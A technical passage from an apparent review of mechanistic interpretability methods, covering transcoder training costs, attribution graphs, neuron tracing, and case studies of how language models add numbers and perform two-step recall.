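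Most researchers can't store that much. Lindsey and colleagues suggest keeping a buffer of a million or more tokens and refilling it as training uses them up. A small buffer limits how well the tokens can be shuffled. Ameisen and colleagues got significantly worse results without shuffling, but Lindsey and colleagues found that skipping it made training less stable and had little effect on the finished transcoder.

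At 16-bit precision, 67 billion parameters take up 134 gigabytes of memory, more than one H100 can hold, and the algorithm that updates them needs additional memory for its own data. Researchers therefore split the features among several chips. Each chip computes what its features write to every layer, and the chips then add up their partial results over the network. A CLT needs the same amount of arithmetic per chip as a set of PLTs, but it multiplies the network traffic by the number of layers. If the connections between machines are slow, the chips sit idle much of the time.

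Feature activations are so sparse that nearly all the decoder arithmetic at a token position multiplies by zero. A program can skip this arithmetic by looking up only the decoder vectors of active features. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that this could reduce the number of operations by a factor of up to half the number of layers, which would be 13 for Gemma 2 2B, but they hadn't implemented it. McDougall and colleagues implemented it and report that the computation then grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square, although the number of parameters still grows with the square.

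In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) put several of these measures into an open-source library. They trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers, on 300 million tokens. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s. The library switches to sparse decoding once that becomes faster, which for a dictionary this wide happens at about 100 active features per token. The run fell below that number a third of the way through. Storing the activations at 8-bit precision and compressing them reduced the cache from about 20 terabytes to about 4, a larger reduction than the factor of 3.6 that the paper elsewhere gives as the maximum. The lower precision adds a 12.5% error to the stored activations.

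This run also gives a rough check on Anthropic's estimates. By the rule of thumb, a CLT of this size needs about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 20 H100 hours at half the chip's peak speed. The actual run took 136 hours. The rule counts only arithmetic, and a real run also takes time to load data and move it between chips. A group without Anthropic's infrastructure will probably need several times the hours in the table.

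### The cost of each graph

Once a dictionary exists, producing a graph takes little compute, because a program can run many of the backward passes at once. By default, *circuit-tracer* limits a graph to 7,500 feature nodes and processes 256 at a time, so a graph needs at most about 30 batches. The library's tutorial for Gemma 2 2B runs on Google Colab's free chips, which have 15 gigabytes of memory.

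Reading the graph takes the most work. According to Ameisen and colleagues, a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers have to label the important features, group them and test the result. They train a dictionary only once, but they have to repeat this work for every prompt. Lindsey and colleagues say that measuring how long researchers take to correctly explain a new behaviour is an open problem. Without such measurements, nobody can say how many hours a better dictionary saves.

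*CLT-Forge* can automate part of the work. It scans a large body of text, for example 10 million tokens, collects the passages on which each feature is most active, and can use a language model to write a description of the feature. Unlike supernodes, these descriptions can be reused for any prompt.

### Cross-layer or per-layer transcoders

A PLT feature has one decoder vector, while a CLT feature in 18L has nine on average. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate what the extra vectors achieve with the patent-office prompt "Examiner interviews are available via":

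| Dictionary for 18L | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| CLT, 10 million features | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLTs, 10 million features in total | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are close, but the replacement scores differ because losses to error nodes multiply along a path, and PLT paths are longer. On another prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. If we assume the same lengths here and raise each completeness score to the power of its path length, we get 0.60 for the CLT (0.80^2.3) and 0.40 for PLTs (0.78^3.7), close to the actual replacement scores. Some of that agreement is luck, since the lengths come from a different prompt. Shorter paths can also be misleading, because a CLT can skip steps that the model takes.

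The two dictionaries in the table have the same number of features, but the CLT has about five times as many parameters, so it takes more compute to train. When Ameisen and colleagues matched training compute, CLTs did better on some measures and about equally well on others. A CLT needs fewer features for the same quality, which makes up for the extra compute each feature requires.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. They gave the PLTs four times as many features as the CLTs, so that both had roughly the same number of parameters, and trained each on 100 million tokens. By the rule of thumb, training both also took about the same amount of computation. Over 260 prompts, the CLTs generally had higher replacement scores at a given level of sparsity when no more than a few hundred features per token were active, though the difference was not dramatic.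 Tests on Llama 3.2 1B gave the same ranking.

The same group tried to match the benefits of a CLT with less compute by using skip transcoders, which are PLTs with an additional linear map from the layer's input to its output. On GPT-2, the map reduced the reconstruction error but generally didn't raise the replacement score, possibly because it also passes on errors from earlier layers. On Llama, it helped overall, though less than a CLT did. The group also fine-tuned a GPT-2 skip transcoder to make the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. The match improved, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. A dictionary that does better on reconstruction error or predictions can therefore produce less complete graphs.

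PLTs are easier to train because a researcher can train one layer at a time on a single chip. For someone without a cluster, this ease may matter more than the difference in scores.

### Existing tools and dictionaries

Many small open models already have trained dictionaries. Anthropic released the *circuit-tracer* library in May 2025 with examples for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The library has since added support for more dictionaries, and its documentation from May 2026 covers every model in the table below except Llama 3.1 8B, whose transcoders come from the research group OpenMOSS.

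| Model | PLTs | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Gemma 3 270M and 1B | Yes | 256,000 or 512,000 features |
| Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B | Yes | None listed |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | 524,000 features |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | None listed |
| Qwen 3, 0.6B to 14B | Yes | None listed |
| GPT-OSS 20B | None listed | Yes |

The larger CLT for Gemma 2 2B has slightly more features than the one in Anthropic's cost estimate, so using it instead of training a new one saves about the estimated cost.

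The Gemma 3 dictionaries come from Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025 and describes as a full set of tools for the whole model family. It includes SAEs and per-layer transcoders, with and without skip connections, for every layer of all five models, plus fine-tuned versions for the chat models. The CLTs cover only the two smallest models. Even for those, McDougall and colleagues reduced the training needed by building the starting weights from already trained single-layer dictionaries and leaving out features that repeated those of an earlier layer. In the forum post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team writes that it has given lower priority to fundamental research on tools such as SAEs.

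All the models in the table have public weights. Outsiders can't prepare a closed model such as Claude for tracing, because both training a dictionary and computing a graph require access to the model's internal activations.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to prepare for tracing. Each of their MLP layers consists of many small networks called experts, only a few of which run for each token. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that most leading open models now have this design. They advise against transcoders with fewer than about four times as many features as the layer has neurons, which in practice rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models. For example, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons in each of its 40 layers, so transcoders of the recommended width would need about 21 million features in total, for a model that activates only about 3 billion parameters per token.

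### Tracing with raw neurons

Training a dictionary isn't strictly necessary. Ameisen and colleagues note that neurons can replace CLT features without changing the rest of the procedure. In their tests, however, neurons did much worse than CLTs or PLTs. Those tests included only neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold. Arora and colleagues object that the tests omit the most obvious comparison, which is to select neurons by their attribution to the output.

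Arora and colleagues did this with RelP, a method that scores a neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output logits. When computing the gradient, RelP holds the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their recorded values, as an attribution graph does. It also treats the nonlinear part of each neuron as a fixed factor. Where the model multiplies two varying quantities, RelP halves the gradient so that the total attribution stays the same from layer to layer. RelP scores every neuron in one backward pass, while the older method they compared it with needs ten. Because neurons are part of the model itself, RelP doesn't have to reconstruct anything and has no error nodes.

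The researchers used this method to find the circuit of about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, but a list of neurons doesn't show how they interact. When the researchers traced connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed roughly 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness, far too many for anyone to read.

Arora and colleagues also looked for a circuit like one that Anthropic had found with CLTs. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and automatic tracing returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups that matched the CLT supernodes, including "Texas" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer. The researchers chose the neurons by hand and already knew which groups to look for, which makes the match less striking, but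 the interventions are independent evidence that these neurons matter. The study also didn't have to label the neurons, because another project had already produced descriptions of them. For a new model, someone would have to do that first. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested neurons as a replacement model, keeping only the most active ones in each layer of Gemma 3 4B. The result was poor at first. They then trained a small correction for each layer, a matrix of 2,560 by 2,560 numbers that adjusts the layer's output. With these corrections, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than with transcoders, although the neurons still reconstructed each layer's output less accurately. The matrices for all 34 layers contain about 220 million numbers in total, while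 a single transcoder with 262,000 features, for one layer of the same model, has about 1.3 billion.

Neurons compared less well with transcoders on replacement scores. On 30 prompts, with 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. Neurons can also be hard to interpret where a transcoder feature is clear. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and each also responds to unrelated things. The transcoder has features specifically for red, each combining two to four neurons.

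For a first look at a new model, neurons are the sensible choice because they need almost no preparation. A dictionary is worth training mainly for the narrow concepts that neurons miss. Neurons can also speed up that training. Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized a transcoder's encoder vectors with the directions that neurons read, and training reached the same loss sooner and left fewer features that never activate than with random initialization.

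### Models trained to be sparse

Another approach is to train the language model so that its circuits are small. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a model's weights to zero during training. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so there is less to trace. They searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of a set of simple tasks, both in a sparse model and in an ordinary dense model that predicted text about equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Removing them while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, so the model depended on them.

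*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether a single weight can have an explanation of its own. The models tested were a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and, as a control, the small dense model Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed the test, far more than in the dense ones. All of these are small research models, and the results don't show that a sparse model could match a leading dense one.

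Sparse training alone doesn't explain an existing model, so Gao and colleagues propose bridges, which are linear maps between the layers of a dense model and those of a new sparse model. They train the bridges and the sparse model together, so that a computation can switch from one model to the other at any layer and still predict text well. A researcher could then study a circuit in the sparse model and apply the result to the dense one. But researchers would still have to train a sparse model once for each dense model.

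## Adding 36 and 59: one prompt's trace and the general method

Addition is a good test of how far a single trace generalises, because researchers can list every input and know the right answer to each. Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their tests, Haiku correctly answered every sum of two numbers below 100, and their smaller model, 18L, got 98.6% right. 18L has similar but less precise features.

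To find out what each feature does, the researchers ran all 10,000 prompts from "calc: 0+0=" to "calc: 99+99=" and recorded the feature's activation at the equals sign. They drew the results as an operand plot, a square grid with one operand along each side. A feature that responds to one operand produces stripes, one that responds to a particular sum produces a diagonal line, and one that responds to the last digits of both operands produces a regular grid of dots. The plot describes the feature completely for these prompts, which is rarely possible for features about other subjects. Ordinary text examples had misled the researchers into labelling one feature "the sum ends in 5", because numbers ending in 5 tended to follow it. The operand plot showed that it responds only when the operands end in 6 and 9.

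### The trace

The graph starts from three kinds of information about the operands: their last digits, their exact values and their rough size. The two paths that are easiest to follow run in parallel (an underscore stands for any digits, and ~ means "about"):

| Stage | Last digit | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Operands | _6 and _9 | ~30 and ~59 |
| Lookup table | _6 + _9 | ~36 + ~60 |
| Sum | _5 | ~92 |

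These paths meet in features for sums ending in 95, which promote the output "95". Neither path is enough alone, but together they strongly favor 95, which ends in 5 and is three away from 92. The next closest number ending in 5 is 85, which is seven away.

None of these steps involves carrying a 1. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku how it had got 95, and it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They also traced the "95" in that conversation and found the same kinds of features as in the short prompt. They explain this by proposing that the model learned to add separately from learning to describe addition, which it learned by imitating explanations in its training text.

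### Why there is a lookup table

The features in the middle row of the table respond to combinations of operands. Ameisen and colleagues call them lookup-table features because they work like entries in a memorised addition table, and give a short proof that an intermediate step of this kind is necessary.

Suppose that a feature at the equals sign reads both operands directly. Its pre-activation is then a sum of one term for each operand and a constant:

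$$h(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$$

For the four problems 1+4, 2+3, 1+3 and 2+4, it follows that

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

because both sides contain $u(1)$, $u(2)$, $v(3)$, $v(4)$ and twice the constant. A general "sum = 5" feature would have to be active on 1+4 and 2+3, so both terms on the left would exceed its threshold. At least one term on the right must then exceed it too, and the feature is also active on 1+3 or 2+4, where the sum is 4 or 6. This is the parallelogram constraint. It assumes that each operand contributes the same amount whatever the other operand is, so attention weights and normalisation must not change between the four problems.

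A feature for "_6 + _9" doesn't have this problem. It needs one contribution from a first operand ending in 6, another from a second operand ending in 9, and a threshold that only the two together can exceed. A later feature for sums ending in 5 can then add up the outputs of "_6 + _9", "_7 + _8" and the other pairs.

### Changing the digits

The researchers tested the graph by reversing the activations of one supernode at a time, as they had on the acronym prompt. Reversing the "_6" features suppressed the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98 with high confidence. Reversing the "_9" features led it to answer 91. Both answers keep the correct tens digit, which supports the separation into two paths, but the graph doesn't explain the new last digits. Ameisen and colleagues caution against inferring a rule from such number patterns. Adding the remaining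 9 to itself could explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but the same rule would give 92 in the second test, because 6 + 6 ends in 2.

In the opposite test, reversing the rough-size features of the operands suppressed the size path without affecting the last-digit path. Reversing the "_6 + _9" features spread Haiku's answers over a range of about five numbers, and reversing the "sum ends in 95" features spread them more widely.

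Text that contains no written sum provides a better test of the lookup table. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues noticed that the "_6 + _9" feature was also active in academic citations, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the model has to predict 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced "_6 + _9" with "_9 + _9", the prediction changed to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. This replacement specifies the new digit, whereas reversing a feature only removes the old one. Suppressing the lookup feature had little direct effect on the output and changed the prediction mainly through later sum features. Suppression therefore tests indirect effects that the graph's own arithmetic does not guarantee.

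The same feature is active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement starts at minute 6, earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the next number is 45. In the code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9" but also activate features that lead to 27. One trace thus uncovered a component that Haiku uses in many contexts. How the model recognises that a citation calls for addition is still unexplained.

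### From one trace to x + y

The graph for 36+59 shows only one entry in the lookup table. Lindsey and colleagues, the group from five organisations, describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. In their example, a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but can't directly show how it computes x + y. They suggest merging the graphs of many prompts as future work.

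Another route is to use the virtual weights behind the graph's edges. Between a source feature $s$ and a later target feature $t$ at the same token position, the part of the weight that doesn't involve attention is the same for every prompt:

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\Big) \cdot W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

A complete table of these weights would be a wiring diagram of the features, apart from the connections that attention makes between positions.

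The difficulty is interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap and almost every pair has some nonzero weight. Many of these weights never matter, because the two features are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of an 18L feature that promotes names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. They then examined the connections of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active on the same token. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, because some of those pairs might be active together in text outside the sample.

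One remedy is to weight each connection by how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

The abbreviation stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. The fraction is zero for features that are never active together, so their connection disappears. For the game feature, this ranking kept sensible connections, such as one to a feature for ultimate frisbee, and removed many unrelated ones. But it can give a high score to a pair with a tiny weight just because both features are often active. It also handles inhibition badly, because a feature that reliably switches another off is rarely active at the same time, so an important negative connection looks like interference.

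For addition, the researchers used a simpler remedy and kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. In 18L, 2,931 features are prominent on these problems. Most of the remaining connections made sense when the researchers compared the operand plots of the two connected features. Features for single operands feed lookup-table features, which feed sum features of different precision, which feed the output. Some lookup-table features also promote matching answers directly. Almost no feature represents the complete answer before the last few layers.

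This map covers the whole addition table, not just 36+59. It works because addition is a small, regular domain in which every feature has an exact description. Outside addition, Ameisen and colleagues found most global connections hard to understand. The map also leaves out how attention brings the operands to the equals sign, and it describes the CLT rather than Haiku.

### Numbers on a helix

A rival account of addition starts from the way models represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three open models with six to eight billion parameters. They found that the residual stream for a number contains a part that grows steadily with the number and parts that repeat at regular intervals. They describe it as a generalised helix:

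$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^T$$

with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$ turns these nine numbers into a vector in the residual stream. Each period places the number on a circle like the hand of a clock, and the model can add two numbers by adding their angles. For 36 and 59, measured in full turns:

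| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | odd |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 (one full turn) | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 (after one full turn) | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 95, ignoring hundreds |

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small models. They tested the helix by activation patching, taking a prompt with a different first operand and replacing that operand's vector with the fitted helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.2. Patching in the model's full vector raised it by 8.3, and patching in only the vector's nine main directions of variation raised it by 6.1. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the operands' helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later MLP layers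 convert it into an answer.

This account is weakest at the middle step. Adding angles requires products, as in $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that calculation in the model. They know what goes into layers 14 to 18 and what comes out, but not how those layers convert one into the other. Lookup-table features are a proposed mechanism for this kind of step.

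Both accounts split the problem into separate calculations that combine at the end, without needing a carry. Ameisen and colleagues call the helix work complementary and regard their features as roughly high- and low-precision versions of the Clock algorithm. They also found important features that do not fit regular periods, such as one for numbers starting with 95. Later in 2025, Lindsey and colleagues, including Ameisen, treated the difference as a limitation of transcoders. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not geometry, so it can "shatter" a smooth structure into separate pieces. On this view, the lookup table may consist of pieces of a helix.

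*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a wider split of this kind in research on arithmetic, between evidence that models use algorithms and evidence that they use a "bag of heuristics". It tries to connect the two by following addition layer by layer in LLaMA-3-8B.

### What would reconcile the two accounts

The addition trace comes from Haiku and the helix from three other models, so the two research groups may have found different methods. A direct comparison would look for both structures in one model. If lookup-table features are pieces of a helix, moving 36 to the position of 39 on the period-10 circle should switch off "_6 + _9" and switch on "_9 + _9". Removing the circles should also disable the lookup table. If the lookup table kept working, the model would have a way to add that does not depend on the helix.

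In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for another task in Haiku, deciding where to break a line in fixed-width text, which requires keeping count of the characters in the line. Ten features represent the count, each active over a limited range, and about two are active at a time. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The ten features lie along this curve, and combining neighbouring ones reproduces it closely. Shifting the count within the six dimensions changed where Haiku broke the line. The features and the curve describe the same structure, but the curve is simpler. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces in the feature description a "complexity tax".

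The attribution graph was still useful. The group had first tried patching and probing without it and made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. But fitting a curve takes a lot of research time and requires a quantity that someone can name and measure.

For addition, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to filling the gap in the Clock account. The researchers studied Llama 3.1 8B on plain sums and on questions about hours, weekdays and months. When asked which month is six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only later converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from the month question into a plain addition prompt, the model's answer shifted to 14.

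This step was traced to 28 neurons in the MLP layer at layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer left accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, each neuron writes in a fixed direction, and its activation determines how far. The sum of these contributions points to the right angle for the answer.

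Individual neurons can look like lookup-table entries. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the residual stream. On the hours task, one reading of a period-5 neuron responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. On its own, this neuron looks like a table entry for one combination of remainders, but its group as a whole computes an angle. Only about 17 of the 28 neurons split the operands between their readings this way on the cyclic tasks, and none do on plain addition.

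The parallelogram constraint applies to units that compare a single sum with a threshold, so it does not apply to a Llama neuron, which multiplies two readings. Suppose one reading is $a+b-4.5$ and the other is $5.5-(a+b)$. For whole numbers, both are positive only when the sum is 5. Llama's nonlinear function does not change a reading's sign, so the neuron's output is positive only for that sum. A single neuron can therefore do what the proof rules out for a transcoder feature. Ameisen and colleagues apply the constraint to their own models' neurons as well as to the CLT. In Llama, however, a transcoder might need lookup-table features for a step that the model performs without them.

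Feucht and colleagues' results also suggest caution about geometry. Llama represents months on a circle of twelve at the position of the month's name. At the last position, the researchers could not reliably find such a circle until layers 22 to 25, after layer 18 had already combined the inputs. The circle therefore doesn't establish that the model adds months by moving around it, and a clear shape in the activations is weak evidence of how a model calculates. The researchers' own account is also incomplete. They probably missed some neurons with long periods, and they had to enlarge the signal tenfold to steer answers along the circles.

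The answer may also differ between models. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on addition from scratch. When an answer took several tokens, each token required a sum modulo 1,000, and the models developed circular representations. When the answer fitted in a single token, several strategies worked, and the representation varied with the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. Results from Llama therefore do not establish how Haiku adds. Researchers could run the missing experiment on Llama, because per-layer transcoders already exist for the 8B model. They could use these to trace the same sums and check whether any lookup-table features at layer 18 write to the same circles as the 28 neurons.

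## Two-step recall: whether the graph follows the model's own steps

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Haiku might do the same, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph to find out which.

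The graph contains two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin". On the longer one, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", while features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capital cities in general. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then activate "say Austin" features. The shorter route links "Dallas" to "Austin" without going through "Texas".

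The researchers chose their labels and supernodes before testing them in Haiku itself. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku continued with something other than a capital.

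The researchers also replaced Dallas with Oakland in the same sentence and got a matching graph, with "California" and "say Sacramento" in the corresponding places. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swapping in features for places that aren't US states also worked, but some of these needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fit less naturally into this mechanism.

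Some of these results were almost certain in advance because the experiments used constrained patching. The fall in "Texas" after "Dallas" was suppressed mostly repeats the graph's own arithmetic, as does the acronym result for "Digital" and "say D_". Lindsey and colleagues give more weight to changes in the output. Sacramento is a specific answer that appears nowhere in the prompt, so Haiku's later layers probably combined California with the request for a capital. The California features also write to later layers and might promote "Sacramento" by themselves, but a feature that is active on all sorts of text about California would be unlikely to do so.

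The swap doesn't show how much the model relies on the Texas step in an ordinary run, because the researchers chose how strong to make the intervention. The Dallas prompt was also selected from the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Texas in other models

A group from five organisations, also led by Lindsey and colleagues, repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". "Texas" features became active first, followed by "say Austin" features. There were again shortcut paths from Dallas to Austin.

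Both graphs rely on transcoders, so a flaw common to transcoders could produce "Texas" in both. The neuron circuit that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct doesn't have this weakness, because its "Texas" and "say Austin" groups consist of the model's own neurons. The researchers traced 50 questions about state capitals, excluded 12 neurons from the circuits by hand, and tested each group's effect on the answer by multiplying its activations by a fixed factor.

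Neuron graphs also contain influences outside the chain from Dallas to Austin. *ADAG* (2026), which groups neurons and describes the groups automatically, reports one cluster that promotes state names and capitals and responds to the link between Fort Wayne and Indiana. Several other clusters work against the answer, including one that consistently suppresses the names of capitals such as Lincoln, Montgomery and Sacramento.

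Two-step prompts are easy to produce in bulk, and the middle step is known in advance. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses 100 prompts of the form "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", changing the city and sometimes replacing the state with a country. It has a language model label the transcoder features in one version of each prompt's graph and the 150 most influential neurons in another. A middle step that appears in both versions is unlikely to be an artifact of the transcoder.

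### Measuring mechanistic faithfulness

Mechanistic faithfulness is how far the replacement model uses the same steps as the original. Ameisen and colleagues measured it on their 18-layer model, 18L, by making a change and checking whether its effects matched the graph.

In one experiment, researchers switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded how much the activation of each later feature changed. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigns to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.72. Influence in the graph is therefore a fairly good guide to which features affect which others.

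The figure has three limits. The patch covered the feature's own layer and the next two, and features that read within that range receive mainly direct contributions, which agree with the graph by construction. The comparison ignored whether effects were positive or negative. It also measured the effect of one feature on another, not on the model's answer. The researchers report a separate test of effects on the answer, using 20 prompts, in which graph influence predicted the effect of removing a feature better than either the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output.

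A stricter experiment compared the whole local replacement model with 18L. The researchers disturbed both at a single token position and measured how far the disturbance had shifted the activations at each later layer. One layer on, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 differ by

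$$2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

so at this distance the local replacement model seems to get the size of the effect about right and the direction roughly right.

The discrepancies compound over further layers, so the direction gets gradually worse and the size can be far off. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators cause this, since the original model rescales its activations after a disturbance and the local replacement model can't. The largest CLTs were slightly less faithful in direction and clearly worse in size, even though larger CLTs reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately. PLTs and CLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities.

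These numbers look worse than the successful experiments on Dallas or the acronym would suggest, partly because those experiments test the graph less strictly. They usually change a whole supernode at once, check only whether the activity of other supernodes goes up or down, and use the layer range with the largest effect. They are better evidence for a coarse claim, such as that Haiku uses the state to find the capital, than for the strength of any single edge.

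### How a CLT shortens paths

The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" needs a step from a capital to its country, much like the step from Dallas to Texas. This is the prompt whose paths averaged 3.7 steps with PLTs and 2.3 with a CLT.

Much of this difference comes from repetition. In many models the residual stream vector grows longer from layer to layer, and each layer divides what it reads by that length. Suppose "Copenhagen" contributes a component of length 1 to a vector of length 10. If the vector later grows to length 100, the component falls from 10% of the length to 1% and has little effect on later layers unless the model keeps amplifying it. One path in the PLT graph shows this amplification as seven steps, all through Copenhagen features. The CLT replaces these steps with layer 1 features that write directly to the later layers. This makes the graph easier to read, and one missing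 feature no longer breaks the path.

However, the CLT graph also omits an interaction. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other through the later layers. Ameisen and colleagues write that the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here if this interaction also happens in the model. We can't tell from the PLT graph alone whether it does, because that graph also describes a replacement model.

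### A two-step network with a one-step explanation

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines this problem in a network whose steps are known. The researchers set the weights of a tiny network by hand. It has two MLP layers, no attention, and four inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1. It has to determine whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer compares the members of each pair:

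$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer combines the comparisons:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

For $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=-1$ and $d=1$, the two values in each pair differ. Then $e$ and $h$ are 1, $f$ and $g$ are 0, and $i$ is 1. If $c$ and $d$ were equal, only $e$ would be 1 and $i$ would be 0. Each of the nine quantities has its own direction in the residual stream, so the researchers could see exactly what each transcoder feature reads and writes.

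They trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. Both reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. The second-layer features of the PLTs read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the network does. Under enough pressure to be sparse, the CLT used only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote that answer directly to the output of the second layer. The other four detected a pair whose members are equal.

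Such a shortcut is possible because a formula with a single step gives the same answers:

$$i = \sum_{s,t \,\in\, \{-1,\,1\}} \text{ReLU}\big(s(a-b) + t(c-d) - 3\big)$$

Each of the four terms is 1 for one of the yes inputs and 0 for every other input. The formula and the network give the same answers on all 16 training inputs, but they can differ on other inputs. For $a=1.5$, $b=-1.5$ and $c=d=1$, the network gives 1 and the formula gives 0. An intervention also distinguishes them. If a researcher stops $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ from reaching the second layer, the network always answers no, but the formula still works because it never used those quantities.

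The CLT's sparsity penalty favours the shortcut because it depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes, which grows more slowly than the number of layers the feature writes to. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate features, each writing one of these vectors, would total 4. The tanh in the penalty further reduces the extra penalty for writing to more layers. A TopK dictionary has no such penalty, so additional decoder vectors are not penalised at all. Shallow shortcuts often require more features in the dictionary, but the penalty applies only to active features.

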